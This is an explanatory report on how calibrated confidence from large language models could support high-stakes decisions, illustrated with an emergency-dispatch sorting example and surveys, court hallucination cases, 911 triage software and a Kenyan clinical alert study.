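# Calibrated confidence and the use of large language models in high-stakes decisions

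## What confidence and calibration mean for a person who must decide

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind a chatbot, is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. Emergency managers, doctors and intelligence analysts can use one to get through reading that would take people too long. Whether they should depends partly on how often the model errs and on its confidence, meaning its stated or measured estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Statisticians call the match between confidence and outcomes calibration. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

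Suppose a duty officer in a flood has received 1,000 messages since midnight, and an LLM has sorted them into queues: people trapped, medical need, blocked road, shelter request, and no action. The LLM picks the right queue nine times in ten, so the officer knows that about 100 messages are in the wrong queue, but nothing on the screen shows which ones. One of them may be from a family on a roof whose message went to the road crew. To find it, the officer would have to read every message, and the agency brought in the LLM to avoid that work.

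Now suppose each message has a confidence figure, and the 200 messages with the lowest figures contain 90 of the errors. The officer reads those 200, corrects the 90 errors, and leaves ten among the 800 unread messages. The model is no more accurate than before. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write that two models that are right 90% of the time "are not interchangeable" if only one of them flags its mistakes.

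Two properties are at work here. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it lets the officer know where to start reading. Calibration lets the officer know when to stop. The 800 unread messages are 98.75% right. If they carry figures of about 99%, the officer expects eight errors and gets ten, which is close enough. If they carry 99.9%, the officer expects one. (How many errors are tolerable depends on what each would cost, and so on the action threshold, the probability above which acting costs less, on average, than waiting.)

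Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, define a high-stakes decision as one that could lead to a large financial or emotional loss and would be hard or expensive to reverse. Their example is a householder on a riverbank deciding whether to buy flood insurance. Both parts of the definition matter for the duty officer. A shelter request in the wrong queue can often be fixed within the hour, but if the last boat goes to the wrong village as the water rises, it cannot be brought back in time. They also observe that people get little practice at high-stakes decisions and little feedback on them. For example, an officer who never opens the "no action" queue will not find out what was in it.

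The model's role in the decision also varies. An LLM informs when it condenses forty messages from one street into a paragraph, recommends when it proposes sending a boat there, and acts when it issues the dispatch order. Sorting a queue can amount to a recommendation even though it looks like informing, because the message in position 950 gets no boat unless somebody reads that far. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) draws this line for recruitment in its *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, under which an AI output is generally not the "principal basis" of a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting it. An officer who works down the queue without opening the messages does neither. The European Union's AI Act, whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, classes systems that classify emergency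 calls or set dispatch priorities as high-risk.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

There are four common sources, and they can disagree about the same answer.

**Token probabilities.** An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and computes a probability for every candidate before choosing. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question *q* and an answer of three tokens, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>3</sub>, that is

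$$P(w_1 w_2 w_3 \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid q, w_1, w_2).$$

If the answer is a single letter standing for a queue, the token probabilities give a usable confidence figure, which is the largest of the permitted letters' probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to one. The probability of a longer answer is a product of token probabilities, each at most one, so the answer can look doubtful merely because it is long. Researchers often compensate by taking the *n*-th root of the product for an answer of *n* tokens. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but are separate strings with separate probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) concludes that token probabilities in free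 text reflect fluency more than confidence.

**Verbalized confidence** is a figure, such as "80%", that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. This method works with any model and takes almost no extra computation. But the figure is generated text, and it changes with the wording of the prompt. When Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models, the figures tended to be multiples of five. Some were below 25% on questions with four options, which is incoherent because the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. Researchers do not fully understand where the figure comes from. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) considers whether it is a plain readout of the token probabilities or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

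One way to estimate confidence is to measure agreement among repeated answers. Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If eight runs out of ten agree, the confidence is 0.8. For free text, the software must first group answers by meaning. With ten runs per message, the officer's 1,000 messages become 10,000 requests, at ten times the cost. The method also misses errors the model makes consistently. If the model always picks the wrong one of two villages for a certain name, all ten answers will agree and the confidence will be 1.0.

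**Hedging and refusal.** A system can signal doubt with words like "possibly" or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. According to work reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), models use few hedges because they tend to favour sounding helpful and decisive. Readers also interpret hedges differently. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages mark the range of confidence that phrases from an LLM conveyed. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strong ones.

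The duty officer sees only the text on the screen, which may include hedges, refusals and, if the prompt asks for it, a stated confidence level. The officer can see how often the model's answers agree only if the agency's software repeats the question and displays the count. Token probabilities are available only to programmers, if at all, and less often than they used to be. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveyed commercial models released up to March 2026 and found that Anthropic's Claude models had never returned token probabilities, Google had withdrawn them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them only in some configurations. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that the service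 was working as intended.

The evidence is mixed on whether the confidence signals a user can see are also the best ones. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities the best calibrated, followed by agreement and hedges, with stated numbers last. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, though, which is small by commercial standards. Hsiao used large commercial models to grade other systems' text and found that from the GPT-5 generation on, stated confidence held up better than token probabilities on questions where human graders disagree. These results may conflict partly because of how calibration was measured. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the signal that looks better can change with the measurement method, even for identical answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three signals from one small model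 and judged none of them reliable enough, alone, to decide when a system should abstain, though it used only 50 questions per benchmark. An agency would be unwise to assume that good results for one signal carry over to another, and should test the one its staff will see.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Write *Y* = 1 when an answer is right and *Y* = 0 when it is wrong, and let *c* be the confidence attached to it. The system is calibrated if

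$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value *p* that it uses. The definition concerns groups of answers. One misfiled message at 95% does not refute it, since one in twenty should go wrong at that level; forty misfiled messages out of a hundred would. Nobody can check calibration without knowing the outcomes, so someone has to go back through old messages and establish where each belonged.

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of answers that proved right on the vertical axis. The analyst groups past answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and plots one point per bin. If the system is calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as when only 70% of the answers given with 90% confidence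 are right. If the points are above the diagonal, more answers are right than the stated confidence suggests.

Ten messages are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model attached 90% to five of them and 60% to the other five, with these results:

| Stated confidence | Messages | In the right queue | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

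Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in bin *m*, acc and conf are its accuracy and average confidence, and *N* is the total number of answers. For the ten messages, the result is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. This means confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, and it is too high in both bins.

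The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - Y_i)^2.$$

A right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.225, where lower is better. The one wrong answer at 90% accounts for more than a third of the total. Such a heavy penalty for a confident mistake suits emergency work.

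The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. The ten messages give 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in ten and has the lower in two, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so subtracting ten points from each would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

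A second model sorts the same ten messages equally well but gives every one 60% confidence. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A buyer who looked only at ECE would choose it over the model in the table. The Brier score, where lower is better, favours the model in the table, at 0.225 against 0.24, because it rewards separation as well as calibration. In the decomposition that Lin and colleagues set out, the table model's score is a base-rate term (0.24) plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.025) minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones (0.04). Miscalibration is also easier to fix in this example than a lack of separation. Relabelling every 90% as 80% and every 60% as 40% would reduce the table model's ECE to zero and its Brier score to 0.20, but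 no relabelling could make the second model's constant figure distinguish between cases.

For the duty officer, the constant system marks all 1,000 messages "90%" and is right about 900 of them, so it is well calibrated. But if the officer has time to read only 250 messages, the identical figures don't help in choosing which ones. A random 250 will turn up about 25 errors and leave 75. Suppose a less accurate model is right only 850 times but gives its lowest confidence figures to 250 messages that contain 140 of its 150 errors. Reading those 250 as the check set leaves ten errors. The flood centre is better off with the less accurate model, provided the staff have time to read the 250 messages.

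These measures need careful reading. Five messages cannot be exactly 90% right, so even a perfectly calibrated system would have shown a gap in the top row of the table. Even with 100 messages in a bin, a system with a true rate of 90% will commonly score anywhere from 84% to 96%. If a model's confidence is ten points too high on half its answers and ten points too low on the rest, the errors will cancel out in one wide bin. A single score for a multilingual city could likewise hide differences between languages. Terranova and colleagues found better calibration in English than in the other languages they tested, except French, where the difference was not significant.

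The officer's agency also can't rely on developers' public reports for calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. They attribute the omission to habit, since most benchmarks already record which answers were right. Calibration is harder to measure for free text. A queue assignment is right or wrong, but a summary of forty messages can give the correct street and the wrong number of children, so somebody has to decide what counts as "right" before any of these formulas apply.

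A system that acts raises a further problem because it makes decisions in sequence. It might extract an address, match it to a map and order a boat, with a confidence figure at each step. Multiplying these figures can give the wrong probability that the whole sequence succeeds, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a single coin toss. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time and each has a confidence of 50%, so the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads, the sequence succeeds half the time, but if one needs heads and the other tails, it never succeeds. In a flood, the steps could be linked by a misread street name, which would make both the map match and the dispatch wrong.

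### Reliance

Even a good confidence signal helps only to the extent that it changes what the officer does. Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure reliance. Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both, which requires the person to tell right advice from wrong. An officer with enough time could do that by reading the messages, but one with an hour for 1,000 messages must rely mostly on the confidence signal.

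How often a person agrees with the model is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. When the officer and the model reach the same view, an observer cannot tell whether the officer relied on the model. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had people commit to a judgement before seeing the advice, which shows whether they change their answer when the model disagrees. Suppose the officer first reads a message as reporting a road closure, but the model has classified it as reporting trapped people. If the model is right, switching to its answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. If the officer is right, switching is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is what Raees and Papangelis call correct self-reliance. An officer who accepts all 1,000 assignments makes 900 correct decisions and never under-relies on the model, but catches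 none of its mistakes.

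## What surveys and interviews say limits adoption

Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026 show that many practitioners use LLMs in high-stakes work. One explanation for slow adoption is that agencies will not adopt a system that can't warn them when it is likely to be wrong. If so, practitioners should be avoiding the models and citing unreliable confidence, or something close to it, as a reason. The surveys and interviews provide much less evidence about why agencies hold back, mostly because the researchers did not ask about confidence.

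### Personal use and official adoption

Aid workers have taken up AI largely on their own initiative. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) presents 1,729 survey responses from more than 120 countries, which the academy and its partner Data Friendly Space collected in January 2026. An earlier survey, in May and June 2025, received 2,539 responses.

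| Share of respondents who | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI for work | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| use AI daily or weekly | 70.4% | 75.0% |
| feel AI has improved efficiency | 46.9% | 64.6% |
| believe AI has led to better decisions | 38.1% | 54.0% |
| have had AI training from their organisation | 31.6% | 34.0% |
| report a formal AI policy | 21.8% | 23.3% |
| report wide integration in their organisation | 7.8% | 9.0% |

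Nearly all survey respondents have used AI for work, but only about one in eleven reports wide integration, and nearly a third report no organisational adoption. Most use commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot to write, research, summarise and translate. Local organisations have the most daily users, but only 13% of their respondents report an AI policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies.

The respondents chose to take part, and AI users are more likely to open a survey about AI, so 95.3% is probably too high for aid workers in general. The change between the two surveys could also partly reflect different people answering. Still, at least 86% of the January respondents, or about 1,490 people, must have used AI for work without reporting wide integration. Even a skewed sample can show that many people started using AI without waiting for a well-calibrated model or for their employer.

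The growing belief that AI leads to better decisions also deserves some caution, because people get little feedback on high-stakes decisions in general, as Kunreuther and colleagues observed. For example, an aid worker who never learns that a summary left out a village will remember the summary as a success.

Emergency management offices in the United States report far less AI, partly because researchers asked about the office rather than the person. The *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), by the International Association of Emergency Managers, Argonne National Laboratory and others, covers more than 1,700 emergency managers. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research institute RAND, summarises its results on AI. Some 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had access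 to any AI, and 11% at each level had it in-house. Another 37% of local offices could not get it, and 22% did not know whether they had it. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. Budgets and IT support plainly vary with population, but it is hard to see why distrust of the models would vary so much.

That 23% probably excludes officers who paste messages into personal ChatGPT accounts. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants most often gave LLMs as examples of the AI they used, for tasks such as note-taking, translation and incident action planning. Some had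 a model that their jurisdiction had approved, while others, or their staff, used personal accounts. One official, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses LLMs at night to research the plans he works on during the day.

*Survey* (Carey, 2026) reports that 42% of US emergency call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are still comparing products, so the share in regular use could be much smaller. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, translating, and handling non-emergency calls. This would be a reasonable way to limit the use of a tool whose individual errors nobody can spot in advance, because it keeps the tool away from whole classes of calls where a mistake would do serious harm. But people start most new tools on routine work, so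 the preference is weak evidence about confidence in particular.

An earlier survey of the same sector, the 2025 *Pulse of 9-1-1*, had 1,379 respondents, according to Police1. NENA, the 911 association, ran it with Carbyne, which sells emergency communications software. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) says the survey revealed "increased openness to AI", from which Carbyne stands to gain.

### What emergency managers name as obstacles

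Many of Aspen Digital's participants doubted the accuracy of current models. Officials also lacked confidence in the models' reliability and privacy protections, and they worried about misuse, loss of oversight and impaired human judgement. Some worked in organisations that had not yet approved an LLM and were uneasy about what their teams might be doing with one. They feared that without guidance and training, staff, especially less experienced staff, would miss errors in the output and base recommendations or decisions on them. This is the closest any of these practitioners come to describing the problem of the duty officer who has 1,000 sorted messages and doesn't know which 100 are in the wrong queue.

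Jensen and colleagues name funding, staffing, IT capacity and procurement as the most persistent constraints, and note that researchers have documented the same barriers for decades. They also catalogued 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies, and the results show why a small office might give up before learning anything about a model's errors. Most of the companies do not publish prices, and 68% do not advertise round-the-clock technical help. One in five products needs another product to work, and most need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also lists rigid procurement among the obstacles for 911 centres.

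The RAND study can't establish that money limits adoption more than errors do. Its account of what holds offices back comes mainly from earlier literature, especially the 2025 survey of emergency managers. As Jensen and colleagues describe it, that survey found that lack of funding and limited staff expertise were the main obstacles to adopting technology in general. Respondents explaining why their office has no modern mapping software, for example, would have no reason to mention calibration.

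The product catalogue doesn't fill the gap, because Jensen and colleagues did not observe how the products perform, and the risks they examined were privacy, legal trouble, cybersecurity and AI governance. They also drew up 15 design criteria for products that could spread widely, including a low price, little or no training and light integration with existing systems. None of the criteria covers accuracy or warnings of likely error. They were not assuming that the models work well enough, since they say research is still needed on whether LLMs can effectively support emergency management tasks.

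Aspen Digital's questions also influenced the answers. In one, it asked which organisational barriers might delay a participant's preferred uses of AI "beyond technical feasibility". In another, it asked associations of governments about the biggest barriers to technology "beyond funding". Participants still raised errors and money, but answers to questions like these can't be used to rank the barriers. Greenberg and Anderson don't try to rank them, and they don't report how many people raised each one.

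The two reports also agree more than their headlines suggest. Aspen Digital's participants called capacity one of the greatest challenges in their organisations, and Greenberg and Anderson count trust in AI as part of capacity, along with education and training. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two independent studies, because the Markle Foundation paid for both as part of one initiative to encourage responsible adoption, and the RAND team checked its main points against remarks from Aspen Digital's workshops.

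Workshops can show that a worry exists and how it relates to someone's job, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is. This is particularly true when the host wants to promote AI, because emergency managers who have already rejected the technology may not attend. The 2025 survey reached many more offices, but IAEM reports a response rate of nearly 24% for local jurisdictions, compared with 73% for states. More than half of local agencies have at most one full-time employee, and those agencies may have been the least able to find time to respond.

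### Four complaints that sound like distrust

"I don't trust it" can mean several things, and a better confidence signal would deal with only some of them.

Suppose a duty officer needs 990 of 1,000 messages in the right queue and has no time to check any. A model that sorts 900 correctly makes too many errors for this officer to use. A colleague with time to read 200 messages could reach 990 with the same model if its confidence figures were good enough to show which messages to check. Without such figures, the colleague's complaint is that nothing warns of the errors. Both officers might tell an interviewer that they doubt the model's accuracy, and Greenberg and Anderson's account does not distinguish between their complaints. The fear that inexperienced staff will miss errors sounds more like the colleague's complaint, though a more accurate model would ease it too.

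Other officials may worry about who answers for a bad decision. If the last boat goes to the wrong village on a model's recommendation, the blame could fall on the officer, the agency or the vendor. One of Aspen Digital's principles is that public officials remain accountable for decisions based on AI outputs, which gives an official a reason for caution even when the model is usually right. Neither report measures how much this deters anyone. Jensen and colleagues found potential legal concerns for 22% of products, but these were matters such as lawsuits and regulatory action involving the company or product, most commonly patent disputes. They don't show who would be liable for a bad decision made with the product.

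A calibrated model could help a little with liability, since an officer who followed a well-tested confidence estimate of 97% has a better defence than one who followed an unexplained instruction. It would do nothing for privacy, which is the best documented of the four complaints. Jensen and colleagues found potential privacy risk in 94% of products, because the products collect or process data such as names, locations or health records. Aspen Digital's participants who use LLMs unofficially said they enter only public information, because they do not fully understand how the companies store their data. An officer who followed that rule could not give a chatbot a message from a family on a roof if it contained a name, an address or a medical condition, however reliable the chatbot's confidence was.

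None of the workshop questions that Aspen Digital printed mentions confidence, calibration or warnings of likely error. The humanitarian briefing gives no results on these subjects either, although it covers frequency of use, skills, training, policy and perceived benefits. RAND's researchers studied products and did not give practitioners a questionnaire.

At a workshop, Aspen Digital asked participants how they would choose between two solutions that address the same task and provide similar outcomes. This is close to the comparison that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make between two equally accurate models, only one of which flags its mistakes. Greenberg and Anderson list 14 criteria that experts gave for judging AI products, ordered by how often they came up. Performance comes first and cost second. "Risks of error/misuse" comes eleventh and "reliability" twelfth, and the example questions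 under reliability are about local servers and whether the agency can keep working if the technology goes down. The list does not include whether a product marks its lowest-confidence outputs.

That omission is weak evidence that buyers aren't thinking about unreliable confidence, because people seldom ask for a feature they have never seen. Developers publish almost no calibration figures, and many users see no confidence figure unless they ask for one.

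### Whether unreliable confidence blocks adoption

As a claim about individuals, the explanation is wrong, at least for everyday work. Aid workers use LLMs in large numbers, and so do some emergency managers whose employers have not approved them. Nor do agencies seem to be turning away from AI in principle. In a survey by Basu and Sheets that Jensen and colleagues cite, 79% of state emergency management offices wanted AI or machine learning that they were not yet using. (Machine learning includes many systems other than LLMs, so this shows a general appetite and not a verdict on chatbots.)

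Unreliable confidence might even help adoption. A model that sounds equally sure of everything seems more capable than one that keeps expressing doubt, and users will not notice the problem unless they check how its answers turned out. An emergency manager can tell a researcher that the budget is too small or that procurement has taken nine months, but hardly anyone would know if the answers a model gives with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time. Surveys that ask people to name barriers will therefore tend to miss overconfidence, however much damage it does.

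The claim about agencies is harder to judge. There is much better evidence that shortages of money, staff and IT support limit adoption, and these shortages also take effect earlier in the process. Jensen and colleagues describe adoption as running from awareness and evaluation through implementation to routine use, and conclude that many emergency management offices are still in the early stages. An office that can't afford a product, or can't connect it to its dispatch system, won't get far enough to discover that the confidence figures are unreliable. Poor calibration could therefore have little effect on adoption now but a large effect once offices have the money.

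The lack of a good confidence signal may also contribute to complaints about staffing. Greenberg and Anderson describe a jurisdiction with a "trust but verify" rule, under which an experienced planner validates an LLM's assessment of a plan. Agencies fall back on this kind of checking when they can't tell good outputs from bad, and it takes staff time. At one minute per message, a duty officer would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to read 1,000 messages. Reading only the 200 least certain would take three hours and 20 minutes, provided the confidence figures were good enough to put most of the errors among them. An agency with one employee might therefore report a lack of staff when a better confidence signal would remove most of the work. No survey has measured how often this happens.

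What practitioners say best fits a narrower version of the claim, that agencies may be willing to let LLMs draft, translate and summarise, but not to use them for steps where a single unnoticed error could kill someone. Call-centre staff's preference for routine tasks and emergency managers' fear of missed errors both suggest this. But the use of AI that Aspen Digital's participants most often called promising was predictive analytics for decision support, including deciding where to send resources. So they would like help with consequential decisions if they could rely on it.

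A fairly inexpensive survey could test whether unreliable confidence limits adoption. Researchers would describe two equally accurate sorting systems with the same price and privacy terms. The first would give no warning of its errors, and the second would put most of its errors in a set of cases flagged for checking. Researchers would then ask emergency managers whether they would use either system for drafting, sorting and dispatch. If the flagged set made little difference to the answers, unreliable confidence would be a minor obstacle to adoption, though it could still be a serious danger to agencies that adopt such systems. If managers accepted the second system for sorting or dispatch but refused the first, the claim that unreliable confidence limits adoption would have its first direct support.

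## Reports from systems in use

In October 2026, an emergency manager in an Alabama county asked an AI chatbot to help him draw attention to the local risk from Hurricane Isaias. He published the resulting graphic, which showed where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, but it was meteorologically wrong. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, attributes the story to Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard it from a meteorologist. The case raises a question the surveys did not ask, which is whether a reliable confidence signal would have changed the outcome.

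Calibrated confidence probably would have helped with the Alabama graphic only if it had applied to the right question. Myers said the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do", which was to make people focus on the risk in his county. High confidence that the picture met that request would have been justified, but he needed the probability that such winds would hit that stretch of coast. A figure of 15% beside the sting jet would have given him a good reason to call the forecast office before publishing. A single figure for the whole graphic would have been less useful, because he could not have told whether the doubt concerned the wind, the location or the spelling of a town.

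### Errors that are cheap to check

Earlier in 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on a map that included nonexistent towns. *‘Whata Bod’* (Mellen, 2026) reports that the map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed weaker gusts for "Whata Bod". A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that the office had used AI to create the base map for displaying the forecast. The 10% presumably came from the service's own forecast and may have been well calibrated, but the place name beside it was false. Low confidence figures on the place names would have exposed the mistake, as would checking the names against a road map.

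Lawyers have made similar mistakes in much larger numbers. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had invented, usually citations of cases that do not exist. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. The database had 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The total tripled in under ten months, though some of the growth could come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

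These errors come without warning because an invented case looks just like a real one on the page. A reliable confidence signal would probably have prevented some of them. A lawyer who saw 20% confidence beside one citation and 99% beside the others would have been reckless not to look up the first, though some lawyers might have filed anyway. Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, observes that the problem persists despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

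But those warnings apply equally to every citation, so, like the sorting system that marks every message "90%", they don't show which ones to check. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that a specific warning would fail too. For invented cases, looking up the citation is better than even a specific warning because it shows whether the case exists, and Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically. Confidence figures are more useful when a filing misrepresents a real case, because somebody then has to read the judgment to find the error.

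### Dispatch and targeting

Since December 2023, the Seattle Fire Department has used software from the Danish company Corti that listens to all 911 medical calls and messages the dispatcher when it classes a call as suitable for a nurse line. The dispatcher then has to decide whether to follow the message, and can't look up the right answer while the caller is on the line. Callers who go to the nurse line may wait hours if they turn out to need an ambulance. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) describes the software only as AI, so it may not be an LLM, but a dispatcher using an LLM would face the same choice.

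The department says dispatchers make the final decision and that it doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. In a news release, Corti credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. The department's medical director had hoped dispatchers would start using the line at more similar rates, but they did not. Sending more calls to the nurse line helps only if the additional callers didn't need an ambulance, and the department has no figures on whether the AI improves outcomes for callers.

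In Beekman's description, a prompt either appears or doesn't. If that is all the dispatcher sees, a borderline call looks the same as an obvious one. A calibrated probability that the caller can safely wait would let the dispatcher send an ambulance in doubtful cases. Seattle could not currently check such a probability, because the city does not track how long nurse-line callers wait for ambulances. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that city officials are considering whether to track ambulance waits. That data would help, though it wouldn't show on its own which callers came to harm.

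Other emergency services manage without a confidence signal by restricting what the AI does or by checking everything. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026) reports that an AI agent has answered some of the city's 911 calls for two years, mainly about car accidents. A single accident can produce many calls, so a mistake on one of them may matter less than a mistake on a lone caller's report of chest pain. Seattle is also piloting an LLM that extracts medical details from conversations between paramedics and patients. Under the Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), a paramedic corrects the transcript before the LLM processes it, then checks the output before pasting it into the patient's record. These checks should catch many errors, but they take up some of the time the pilot is meant to save.

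The worst outcome among these cases was the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The targeting system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but nobody has publicly established whether an LLM played any part in the strike. Even a well-calibrated model might not have prevented it. A model working from outdated records can be confident and wrong, and officers who ignored other warnings could also have ignored a low confidence figure.

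### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has measured the effects of having an LLM grade its warnings. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their original decision.

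Red stands for a high probability of harm or for severe harm, so the colours are not probabilities. Penda set the boundaries by writing definitions and examples into the prompt. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. In early tests, incomplete patient histories triggered too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that criterion to keep clinicians from ignoring the alerts.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the rest, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits involved the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and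 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The ratings also show how well the colours separated good decisions from bad ones. The table gives the share of visits in which doctors found a clinically meaningful error, grouped by the last colour the tool returned for that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
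| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours help distinguish cases with errors from those without for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests. Doctors found errors in a third of the treatments that ended on green, so a clinic that reviewed only its red cases would miss many mistakes. Some of the mismatch between colours and errors may come from the doctors' ratings, because pairs who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

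Displaying the alerts made little difference at first. Whether or not clinicians could see them, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Because Penda made these changes together, the study can't show which mattered most. Responding to alerts also seems to have taken time, as the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

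Two patients in the study died after visits in which the tool produced red alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The infant's clinician had access to the tool, but red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues judge both deaths potentially preventable. The model produced a usable warning in each case, so better calibration would not have helped unless the warning also reached someone who would act on it.

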